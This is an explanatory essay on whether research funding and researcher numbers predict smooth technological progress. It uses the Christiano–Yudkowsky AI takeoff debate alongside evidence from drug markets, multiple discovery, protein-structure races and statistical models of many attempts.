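# Whether money and researcher attention predict progress in a field

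## The claim and what it predicts

Technology forecasters often have little to go on except a field's inputs: money, researchers' time and, in artificial intelligence (AI), computing power. Economists have long studied how such inputs relate to results. Since 2008 the question has also divided people who try to forecast AI's development. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, holds that valuable problems attract many people, and that progress on a problem with many people working on it usually comes in small steps that an outsider can extrapolate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that single teams have suddenly moved far ahead of everyone else before and may do so again with the most powerful AI systems.

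### Where the dispute came from

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay that retells the dispute, describes Hanson as a gradualist who expected AI to change the world as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did, over decades, with each invention making the next ones possible. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built something like human intelligence, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it far beyond humans within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also thought the first such AIs would be uploaded human brains. Machine learning then moved much faster than brain uploading, which made his version of the argument somewhat less relevant.

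Christiano took over the gradualist side in 2018 with a post called "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The post predicts that world output will double within some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, a forecast that can be checked, at least in principle. World output was then doubling about every 25 years. Christiano gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three. He and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff at length in the autumn of 2021, mostly in online chat, and the clearest statement of the claim about money and attention comes from that debate.

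According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the speed of AI takeoff affects how much warning the world gets. A gradual takeoff would be obvious before it became dangerous. Researchers could test how systems slightly below human level behave, and governments would have time to act, although many states and companies would shape the outcome and nobody would control it. In a sudden takeoff, transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) might arrive while conventional wisdom still put it thirty years away. Researchers would have to prepare safety methods in advance, without trial and error. Someone who expects a slow takeoff should therefore work more on building the capacity to steer governments and companies, and less on getting every technical detail right beforehand.

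### Two premises

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a new program that learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. He suggested that if the advance was as large as it looked, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Christiano replied the next day that when many people are working on a domain and making slow, steady progress, he is surprised by giant jumps and does not expect them to make up most of the progress. He added that if a domain is worth a lot of money, many people will generally be working on it. He described both as "claims about what is typically true", and therefore also as his best guess about transformative AI.

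Christiano's wording is more careful than the short version of the argument that usually circulates. He starts from a domain that has both many researchers and a record of slow, steady gains, and does not say that many researchers are enough for steady progress. He also does not rule out large advances. But his remark about where most progress comes from does exclude fields where the sizes of advances are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large ones make up much of the total, and where those few arrive as jumps. In such a field, a forecaster could be right about nearly every year and still miss most of the progress.

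One counterexample cannot refute a claim about what is typical, and Yudkowsky worried that such a claim could be used to explain away anything. Christiano responded by putting his claim in terms of probabilities. The chance of a large jump depends on how fast earlier progress was, how many people worked on it and how directly they aimed at the measure in question. It shrinks as the field gets more crowded but never reaches zero. An opponent gets credit for a surprise only if they gave it higher odds beforehand, and they must also lose credit when results come in as expected. Christiano said a big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded domain would seriously challenge his view, with "big" and "uncrowded" defined in numbers.

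EfficientZero did not meet that standard. The writer Gwern estimated that the best comparable earlier method would have needed about four times as much play to reach the same level. Christiano thought the true figure might be higher, but he guessed that the two preceding years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold gains, so another fourfold gain was hardly a break from the trend. The best previously published result on the test came from a small academic group, and he doubted that any large lab had tried hard to beat it. Yudkowsky conceded that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary for software. Both treated EfficientZero as a small piece of evidence because nobody had settled the size of the gain.

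Having many people work on a problem leads to steady progress only if their attempts are independent, meaning that they don't all depend on the same idea or assumption. A hundred teams that share one mistaken assumption will all stall together, and the first team to drop it may leap ahead. One reader of the exchange objected that the causation may run the other way. A field that offers many small, profitable improvements will draw a crowd, because people don't need to be brilliant to contribute, while a field with a few large improvements will have room for few people. If so, a crowd is evidence that a field is now progressing in small steps, but weak evidence about what comes next.

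### Four things a forecaster might predict

"Progress is predictable" can mean that we can predict the pace of progress, which is how fast a measure of performance improves on average, or its smoothness, which is how small the single steps are compared with the average yearly gain. It can also mean that we can predict the date of some milestone, or who will get there first, which may be the main concern of an investor or a general.

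Suppose twenty laboratories work on machines for desalinating seawater, and the best machine yields 100 litres of fresh water per unit of electricity. A forecaster uses their budgets to predict that the best yield will rise by 10 litres a year for ten years, with no single advance larger than that. She expects the best-funded laboratory to reach 160 litres first, in year six.

| | Forecast | Decade A | Decade B |
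|---|---|---|---|
| Pace (average gain per year) | 10 litres | 10 litres | 6 litres |
| Smoothness (largest single advance) | 10 litres or less | 55 litres | 3 litres |
| Date of reaching 160 litres | Year 6 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
| First to reach it | Best-funded laboratory | A team of eight | Best-funded laboratory |

In decade A the machines improve by 5 litres a year for eight years and reach 140 litres. Then a team of eight discards an assumption that all the other laboratories share and reaches 195 in one step. This is a jump, a single advance far above the previous trend. Its size is naturally measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, so a jump of 55 litres at 5 litres a year is eleven years. One more year of ordinary work brings the total to 200, exactly as the forecaster predicted. A water company planning ten years ahead would be satisfied with her forecast, but a rival manufacturer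 that went bankrupt in year nine would not. In decade B she is right about the small steps and the winner but wrong about the pace and date, because the same budgets produced less progress than she expected.

Christiano's premises bear most directly on whether progress is smooth. Predicting the pace of progress from inputs also requires knowing the returns to research effort, or how much faster results come when research input rises by a given percentage. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the 2021 conversations, summarised Christiano's method as relating past effort to past progress in hardware and software, then projecting the effort forward. In AI the relation is often a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and computing power. Christiano said that a big break in the trend linking model size to performance would be significant evidence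 for Yudkowsky's side.

Dates are harder still to predict, because the forecaster has to know which point on the curve corresponds to the milestone. In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need ten trillion operations per second, and projected that supercomputers costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010 and personal computers costing $1,000 by 2030. Yudkowsky credits him with being right about the growth of computing power, but gives him no credit for what he inferred from it about AI. Christiano reads the book as a forecast of human-level AI around 2030, which he considers quite good for its time. They disagree about which point on the curve Moravec meant, and that can't be determined from the curve itself.

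Christiano expects large coalitions with a lot of money and staff to beat small ones systematically. When he and Yudkowsky discussed machine translation, he put more weight than Yudkowsky did on the dull outcome that Google's researchers build the best system. But he also found it quite plausible that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google's translator, and said he would need to study the economics before deciding how surprised to be. A related quantity is the lead, the time between one lab reaching a level of performance and the next lab matching it. If the follower's system is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the lead is also roughly how long the capability stays out of general circulation.

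### Innovation and industry

Much of the disagreement is about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of human ability, is more like an innovation or more like a performance figure for an entire large industry. Yudkowsky raised this distinction on 21 September 2021, and Christiano took it up.

An innovation in this sense is the work of a few people, and its first effects are small. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew, but engineers had to make it much better before it mattered for travel. As they did so, money and people arrived and aviation became an industry, in which many teams make modest improvements that add up. Christiano thinks so few people worked on early aeroplanes because the aeroplanes were not yet worth much. The number of people working on a technology grows with its effect, so it has normally become an industry by the time it can change the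 world. He grouped AI with computers, semiconductors, cars and solar panels, and regarded the atomic bomb as the outer limit of what was plausible. Even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in the country that spent the most on munitions.

Christiano argues that new approaches do replace old ones, but usually start out worse. In a small field, nobody pays attention to a new approach until it beats the state of the art, so its success seems sudden. In a big field, people notice it earlier and invest heavily well before it overtakes the old approach, so an observer can watch the gap close. Someone who extrapolates only the old approach's progress will still be surprised.

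He also roughly ranked fields by how crowded they were. Learning Atari games from very little play was at the least crowded end. Language modelling in 2021 was far more competitive, though still three or four orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors, and he expected work on anything close to transformative AI to be much more competitive still.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky denies that smooth inputs must give smooth results, because a small change can carry a system over a threshold. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies away if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, but grows if it leads to 1.001. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also describes an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a third-tier journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, though the growth rate is the same. Yudkowsky also argues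 that few people may be pursuing the decisive line of work. A trillion dollars could flow into AI research while the prototype that matters is built outside the main effort, much as the billions that companies spent on better software in general would not have helped anyone predict AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In his reading of history, advances very often happen where there was too little investment for efforts to overlap.

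He asked whether Christiano's view depends on the path to AGI running through mainstream AI research. Christiano said that it does depend on something like this. The argument is probably most vulnerable on this point, which is also where vague terms do the most harm. Aviation in 1903 was a sparse field if it included only heavier-than-air machines, but a busier one if it also included balloons and airships. If defenders of the view can redraw a field's boundary after the event, they can always claim that the winner worked in an empty field. "Crowded field" therefore needs a strict definition: many teams with substantial resources working on the same measure of performance. The forecaster has to name that measure before the result is known.

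### A prediction about machine learning

In September 2021, Christiano did predict one trend. He said that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind modern AI, was already reasonably predictable because each successive design change had a smaller effect than earlier ones. He expected it to become more predictable as more people worked on it for longer. In November he said that a new design that halved training time was normal at Google, and that he did not expect such gains to get much smaller by 2024, though eventually they would.

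Careful comparisons of benchmark records can test this prediction. It concerns smoothness, so AI could improve much faster every year than it did in 2021 without contradicting Christiano, if single advances became smaller relative to the yearly gain.

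## Whether valuable problems attract many independent attempts

Economists can check Christiano's premise that a domain worth a lot of money will usually have many people working on it. The drug industry is a good place to do so because profit-seeking companies do most of the research, they can choose which diseases to work on, and regulators record new products. Economists estimate an elasticity, the percentage by which research rises when the market grows by 1 percent. An elasticity of 1 means that research grows in proportion to the market.

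### How drug research responds to market size

Comparing drug sales directly with the number of new drugs would mislead, because a good new drug enlarges its own market. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), the economists Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American population. For each category of drug, they held the amount used by people of each age fixed and let only the size and income of each age group change over about thirty years. As the baby boomers aged, the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, for reasons unrelated to pharmacology. When the potential market for a category grew by 1 percent, companies brought out about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs, and 4 to 6 percent more drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold in the United States.

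That response looks enormous because it is measured against the potential market, which is what sales would be if nothing changed except the number and income of people in each age group. In another data source, a 1 percent rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4 percent in actual sales, so the elasticity measured against actual sales is about 1.

Their model gives a reason to expect this. In it, each dollar of research produces discoveries at a rate δ, the best drug in a category earns a profit of π a year, and the interest rate is r. The owner of the best drug keeps earning until someone finds a better one, which happens at a rate n, so owning it is worth π/(r + n). Companies keep entering until a dollar of research yields a dollar of expected value, or δπ/(r + n) = 1. Rearranged, this is n = δπ − r, so discoveries rise roughly in proportion to profit. They also rise with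 δ, which is higher when the science is easier. A forecaster who sees few teams in a field therefore can't tell from their number alone whether the prize is small or the problem is hard.

Ten years later, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response. They counted new chemical entities launched in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007, and used population, deaths from the relevant diseases and national income to isolate changes in revenue not caused by the new drugs themselves. Their preferred elasticity is 0.23, compared with around 0.5 in most of the earlier estimates they reviewed. At 0.23, a market twice as large gets about 17 percent more new drugs, and it takes about $2.5 billion of additional revenue to support one more drug.

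The response may be weak because prices fall as more companies enter, teams duplicate each other's work, the easier discoveries run out, or it costs more to prove that a drug improves on those already available. In Dubois and colleagues' model, drugs are partial substitutes for each other, but their number would still grow in proportion to total revenue if every drug cost the same to develop. An elasticity below 1 therefore implies that each drug costs more to bring out as the market grows. We can't tell from the estimate whether companies choose to spend more on quality or just find the next drug harder to develop.

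For Christiano's premise, attempts matter more than successes, and attempts seem to respond more strongly to market size. Blume-Kohout and Sood, whose study Dubois and colleagues review, looked at Medicare Part D, a subsidised prescription programme for elderly and disabled Americans. They found that a 1 percent larger market brought 2.8 percent more early-stage clinical trials. Dubois and colleagues suggest that larger markets may attract many more trials, but that a smaller share of those trials lead to a useful drug. The studies measure markets differently, so the gap between 2.8 for trials and 0.23 for new drugs is only a rough comparison.

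Ageing is also about the easiest source of demand to predict. Acemoglu and Linn found that the number of non-generic drugs approved tracked market size at the time, and that the number with new active ingredients also tracked market size five years later. Research typically starts 10 to 15 years before approval, so companies must have been anticipating demand 10 to 20 years ahead. They could do this because the people who would be sixty in 15 years were already forty-five. Companies have no such guide to demand for a technology that has no customers yet.

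### What it costs to move a scientist

University scientists mostly don't sell what they discover, so their response to money has to be measured another way. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, sometimes sets money aside for particular topics and invites applications. Its staff often use these calls to fund topics on which the agency has no active grants. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) compared the calls with the earlier publications of scientists who might have applied, and estimated how much extra money made up for a poorer match between the two.

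Moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity required a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year and calls the change of direction "qualitatively small". Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Its next project could be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys (one standard deviation more similar than average), a vaccine against the monkey counterpart of HIV (average), or a new method of monitoring genetic changes in viruses (one standard deviation less similar than average).

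The similarity score gives most weight to rare topics that two documents share. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th. Switching is hard partly because single pieces of laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, and partly because scientists have specialised knowledge and preferences about their work. The calls may still be worth the extra expense, because Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists.

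The difficulty of moving between topics matters for both links in Christiano's argument. When a topic becomes more valuable, the first researchers to move into it are likely to come from closely related topics. They arrive quickly, but have much the same training and equipment as the people already there. An agency that doubles its budget for a disease may therefore get more attempts without getting many different approaches.

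Within their own specialty, more scientists work on the problems that offer greater rewards. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* models scientists who decide whether to start a project and how long to work on it before publishing. In the model, the most promising projects attract the most entrants, who hurry because they fear that someone else will publish first. Stein (2021) reports the same pattern in data on protein structures. Proteins that looked more promising in advance attracted more competition, and teams completed their structures faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. In the most competitive cases, scientists uploaded their findings two months sooner, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

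Some of this racing is for money rather than credit. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms and found that larger and longer grants made them less concerned with speed. Longer grants also made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. So a funder who wants a variety of attempts can't get it just by adding money.

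### Valuable problems that attract few attempts

Cancer research is the clearest case of a large payoff that comes too late. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with the survival times of the patients enrolled. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when patients have more years to live. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while one for localised prostate cancer took 18. An American patent lasts 20 years, and companies generally file for it when they discover the drug, so little protection is left after an 18-year trial.

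Companies and public funders ran nearly 12,000 trials for metastatic cancers, which have a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent, and just over 6,000 for localised cancers, which have a rate of about 70 percent. They ran more than 17,000 trials for recurrent cancers and about 500 for prevention. Adjusting roughly for the years of life at stake made little difference.

Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers attract less research because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. They looked at cancers for which regulators accept evidence other than survival, so trials can be short even when patients live long. For these cancers, the shortage of research on patients with good survival prospects disappeared. They also found that delay discouraged private trials more than public ones. All six drugs that regulators had approved for preventing cancer relied either on such alternative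 evidence or on publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone lost around 890,000 years of life because of the long delays, worth about $89 billion at $100,000 a year.

Companies are attracted by the part of a problem's value that they can collect soon enough, so a forecaster who starts from its value to society will expect too many attempts. Patients with malaria often cannot pay for a cure, and Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that this leads to too little research on diseases of poor countries. Public money does not fully correct the imbalance. Coburn notes in *Why researchers change direction* that some diseases receive more research funding than others relative to the harm they do worldwide.

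Investors sometimes overlook valuable problems. Dubois and colleagues quote a newspaper report that described gout as a forgotten disease in 2009. Between two and six million Americans had it, but sales of gout medicines had totaled only $53.4 million the year before. A San Diego company called Ardea discovered by accident that a drug it was developing for AIDS might work against gout, then shifted its focus to gout and hoped for sales of $1 billion a year. Anyone predicting the direction of research from existing sales would have ranked gout near the bottom.

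### What the Wright brothers knew

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised the same question about aeroplanes in September 2021. He asked whether the Wright brothers knew a secret, meaning something important that hardly anyone else knew, or whether plenty of people could have invented the aeroplane but saw so little profit in it that they left it to two enthusiasts. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky would favour the first explanation and Christiano the second.

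Christiano thought the brothers did know a few things, but that making something valuable generally takes a lot of knowledge and work. He called this a strong empirical fact about technology, and considered it slightly better established than his premise that bigger returns bring in more people. Either one would make it unusual for a small team to change the world suddenly. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but replied that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough, and that there isn't always a predecessor that could already do much of the same thing. Bensinger added that even in a perfectly efficient market, an undiscovered fact about physics can still surprise people.

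The history of the aeroplane gives some support to each side. The US War Department saw value in flight and gave Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a person. It fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wright brothers paid for their work from their bicycle business. They used a home-made wind tunnel and found that engineers were calculating lift with a badly wrong figure. They also concentrated on giving the pilot control, while Langley and many others looked for a machine that would be stable by itself.

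That counts as a secret, or several small ones. The Wright brothers also had a rival, Langley, with much more money, which is evidence against the idea that the problem was neglected only because it was worthless. However, Christiano's point about the work still needed holds up well. Langley's case is awkward for a forecaster because his grant would have appeared in any count of inputs to the field, yet his approach shared an assumption with other failed attempts.

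### When several people find the same thing

If many teams are working independently, losing any one of them should not matter much, because another will soon make the same discovery. The usual evidence for this is simultaneous discovery. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once a culture has the necessary elements, somebody is very likely to put them together.

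In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases of multiple discovery. Of these, 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and some involved as many as nine. Merton thought that discoveries made by one person were the ones that needed explaining, since a scientist who sees a rival's result in print often abandons the same work without telling anyone. He also found that other people had independently made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries. Much of the work of even a genius could therefore be replaced, although in Kelvin's case it took about thirty people.

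The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton asked in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979) whether chance alone would produce such a pattern. If many people might each find a given idea, and each has a small chance of doing so, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number of discoverers per idea is μ, the probability of exactly k discoverers is μᵏe^(−μ)/k!. Simonton's list of 579 cases fits an average of about 0.8, and Merton's list fits about 1.4. Neither list contains ideas with one discoverer or none, but the formula gives their share.

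| Discoverers of an idea | Average of 0.8 | Average of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 25% |
| One | 36% | 35% |
| Two | 14% | 24% |
| Three or more | 5% | 17% |

On these figures, between a third and just over half of discovered ideas had more than one discoverer, so individual teams are fairly replaceable, but a good deal less so than the word "inevitable" implies. In the model, a large fraction of possible ideas also goes undiscovered.

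That last figure is the least reliable. Ideas that nobody found leave no record, so their frequency comes entirely from the formula, which assumes that all ideas are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that some are hard, with an average of only 0.1 discoverers each. A hard idea is about a sixth as likely to be found by anyone as an idea with an average of 0.8, but only about a fortieth as likely to appear in a list of simultaneous discoveries, because two people have to find it. The lists therefore consist mostly of easier ideas, and they are weak evidence of whether someone else could have found a hard one. If Yudkowsky is right that decisive advances are often ideas that very few people are pursuing, those advances would be badly underrepresented in the lists.

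Forecasters also need independent discoveries to arrive within the forecast period. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them 34 years later, in 1900. Mendel was replaceable in the long run, but a forecast over a shorter period could not have relied on a replacement.

### Races in structural biology

Modern data can measure the gap between independent attempts in months. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to upload each structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive usually keeps each structure hidden for two to six months before releasing it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases in which a second team uploaded the same structure before the first team's was released, so neither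 could have copied the other's entry. Of the structural biologists they surveyed, 80 percent said they rarely or never circulate findings before publication.

The study found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent. The outcomes were hard to predict, and low-ranked teams sometimes beat high-ranked ones. It made little difference to science which team won, because the same structure would have appeared within months without the winner.

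The five percent figure understates how often teams duplicate each other, because it excludes teams that lost before depositing a structure. Hill and Stein separately studied some of these teams, which had already collected their data when a competitor published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost at the last stage, and many added further structures or more analysis of what the protein does. They were also more likely to use the winner's structure to help solve their own. Teams that did this were no longer making an independent attempt, though their work may have become more useful.

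Losing a race to publish also reduces citations less than scientists think. The losing paper gets 21 percent fewer citations than the winner, or 44 percent of the pair's total. Structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a penalty of 59 percent. They put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27 percent, but the archive's records imply about 3 percent. Because the penalty is modest, researchers have less reason to avoid popular problems than they would if second place got no credit, which favours duplication.

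Teams are unusually likely to duplicate each other's work on protein structures, because everyone can see which proteins are unsolved and each has one right answer. In much of science, the hard part is realising that there is a question. The rate at which teams solve the same protein is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a second team would have come up with a new way to build an aeroplane or a new kind of learning algorithm.

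### Crowds that converge

The evidence on the variety of ideas within a crowd is less favourable to Christiano. Even teams that keep their work secret from each other may share assumptions.

Johan Chu and James Evans, in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers per year, its citations become more concentrated on already famous papers. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent. The share going to the top 0.1 percent rose from 1.5 to 5.7 percent. The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields than in small ones. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers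 with too many papers to read rely on well-known ones, so new ideas have trouble getting attention.

Citations are an imperfect guide to what people are trying. An engineer may cite a famous paper out of habit and then do something different. Large fields also tend to be older, and may have better foundational work that deserves the citations. The study still gives a reason to doubt that ten times as many researchers make anywhere near ten times as many independent attempts.

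Researchers also tend to crowd into a field after someone has made an advance there. *Making Our Own Luck* describes a search that found four or five topics a year, over two decades, showing an early signal of a future breakthrough. Its simplest explanation is that a foundational advance, or something like it, attracts scientists' attention and leads them to change direction. If so, the crowd is partly a consequence of an earlier success. Those who join it all start from the same result, and they would all have missed the field a few years earlier.

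Leading scientists can have a similar effect. Myers discusses work by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues showing that after a prominent researcher's untimely death, scientists from neighbouring fields move in, perhaps because they face less competition or fewer gatekeepers. Their ideas were evidently available earlier, and the field had the money and prestige to attract them. A forecaster who counted the field's researchers before the death would have missed that they were keeping others out.

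AI tools may be adding to the convergence. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics overall and 22 percent less engagement between scientists. Researchers who take up AI probably differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as ambition or access to data, so the tools may not account for all of these differences. The narrowing is also small compared with the increase in output, but publishing three times as many papers on a slightly narrower range of topics still means that more of them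 are on similar subjects. Anyone who measures a field's effort by its publications will therefore overestimate how many different things its researchers are trying.

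## Why many attempts can make progress smooth

If a field attracts many independent attempts, whether its progress is smooth depends on how their results combine. Small gains may add up, several teams may race to the same discovery, or users may adopt only the best of many attempts. Adding teams speeds up progress in all three cases but doesn't always make it smoother.

### Many small gains

If researchers in a field find an average of N improvements a year, all of the same size and arriving at random, the number in any one year follows the Poisson distribution that Simonton used for simultaneous discoveries. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is √N. As a share of the average, this is 1/√N, which is 50 percent with four improvements a year, 10 percent with 100, and 5 percent with 400. Each improvement also becomes a smaller share of the average yearly gain, falling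 from a quarter when N is 4 to one four-hundredth when N is 400.

Aircraft design plausibly works like this. Engineers can improve an aircraft's many parts at the same time, and wings may improve a lot in a year when engines improve little.

Real improvements differ in size, which makes progress less steady. If there are N improvements a year and the standard deviation of their sizes is v times the average size, the yearly fluctuation is √((1 + v²)/N). With 400 improvements a year, the fluctuation is 16 percent when v is 3 and 50 percent when v is 10. A field with four improvements a year, all the same size, would also have a fluctuation of 50 percent.

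The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes and roughly estimates that each saved between 0.5 and 4 seconds. The savings add up to 28 seconds, and no change contributed more than a seventh of that. With these sizes, the formula gives a fluctuation of about 30 percent over three months, compared with 25 percent if all 16 changes had saved the same amount. Over a year at the same rate, the fluctuation would be about 15 percent.

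### A race to one discovery

Suppose that n teams of structural biologists are trying to solve the same protein, and each succeeds at a constant rate of h per year. The first success takes 1/(nh) years on average. If the other n − 1 teams carry on and learn nothing from the winner, the second success takes another 1/((n − 1)h) years on average. With ten teams and h = 0.1, the first success takes one year on average and the second takes another 1.1 years. With a hundred such teams, each wait averages about five weeks.

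More teams therefore make the discovery happen sooner and shorten the winner's lead, but they don't make the discovery smaller. A discovery that doubles a battery's capacity does so whether ten teams or a hundred were looking for it.

The date also stays hard to predict, because the standard deviation of this kind of wait equals its average, however many teams take part. When the average is one year, there is a 10 percent chance of success within six weeks and a 14 percent chance of no success after two years. The forecaster also has to guess h for something nobody has done before.

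Completion dates are easier to predict when the work has many successive steps. Suppose there are k equally hard steps, and teams publish each one as soon as they find it, so that everyone starts the next step together. The standard deviation of the total time is then 1/√k of its mean. A project expected to take ten years has a standard deviation of ten years if it needs one discovery, but two years if it needs 25. The winner's lead also shrinks as the number of steps grows. With ten teams and 25 steps, each step takes about 0.4 years on average, and the runner-up finds the last one about 0.44 years after the winner.

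That calculation assumes that teams share their results. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied a series of programming contests. In the earlier contests everyone could see the current best solution, while in later ones the organisers hid all solutions for the first two days. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases of the same length. In closed data-science contests, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, but everyone else's rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts so far, so a crowd that can't see the best result helps much less than its size would suggest.

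### The best of many attempts

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models the efficiency of each new production technique as a random draw from a probability distribution. A manufacturer that needs only one technique chooses the most efficient, and breakthroughs get harder to find as technology advances. Kortum wanted to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of people employed in research rose sixfold.

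The gap between the best attempt and the second best depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which describes how quickly very good results get rarer. Some results have a hard limit, such as the efficiency of an engine. An exponential tail has no limit, but every 10 extra points make a result rarer by the same factor. With a heavy tail, such as a Pareto tail of exponent 2, a result twice as good is only four times rarer. The table gives the expected results of the best and second-best attempts.

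| Distribution of results | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (evenly spread from 0 to 100) | 91 and 82 | 99 and 98 | 99.9 and 99.8 |
| Exponential tail (average 10) | 29 and 19 | 52 and 42 | 75 and 65 |
| Pareto tail (exponent 2, minimum 10) | 57 and 28 | 177 and 89 | 561 and 280 |

With bounded results, extra attempts shrink the gap between the winner and the runner-up from 9 points to 0.1. With an exponential tail, the gap stays at 10 points. With the Pareto tail, it grows from 28 points to 280, and the runner-up's expected result is half the winner's however many teams enter. For any exponent α greater than 1, the runner-up's expected result is 1 − 1/α times the winner's, which is two thirds when α is 3 and one third when α is 1.5.

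A few extreme winners pull these averages up. With an exponent of 2, the winner beats the runner-up by less than 41 percent in half of all contests. But the winner's result is more than twice as good as the runner-up's in a quarter of contests, and more than ten times as good in 1 percent of them.

Heavy tails also make it harder for small gains to average out. If the sizes of improvements follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5, going from 4 to 400 improvements a year reduces the typical relative fluctuation by a factor of about 4.6 instead of 10. So the same increase in effort can make progress much smoother in one field and only slightly smoother in another. Where only the best result counts, it may even widen the winner's margin. A forecaster can't tell these fields apart by counting their researchers.

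### Attempts that share an assumption

All of these figures assume independent attempts. If every pair of attempts has a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then n attempts average out luck only as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.1, 100 attempts count as about 9, so a field that would fluctuate by 10 percent a year with 100 independent attempts would fluctuate by about 33 percent. A thousand attempts count as 9.9, and no number of attempts can count as more than 10, because the luck they all share never averages out.

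The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for races, where a small correlation can matter even more. If 100 teams each have an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that they all fail is about 0.6 percent. Now suppose they all rely on an assumption that has an even chance of being true, and each team has a 10 percent chance of success if it is true and none if it is false. Each team still has a 5 percent chance overall, and the correlation between any two teams is only about 0.05, but the chance that they all fail is now 50 percent. Someone comparing two of these teams would hardly notice the correlation. Engineers were in a similar position when they all calculated lift with the same wrong figure, which the Wright brothers later corrected.

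Copies of one AI model are an extreme case, since they all have the same abilities. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but AI agents can reach only the lowest ones, which make up a share λ of the total. Let x_H and x_A be the spending on human and agent effort, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds apples. The share of apples left on the tree is then

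λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H).

More agent effort shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. If λ is 0.4, agents working alone will leave at least 60 percent of the apples, no matter how many times they run. Two agents may therefore do worse than two humans even if one agent does as well as one human.

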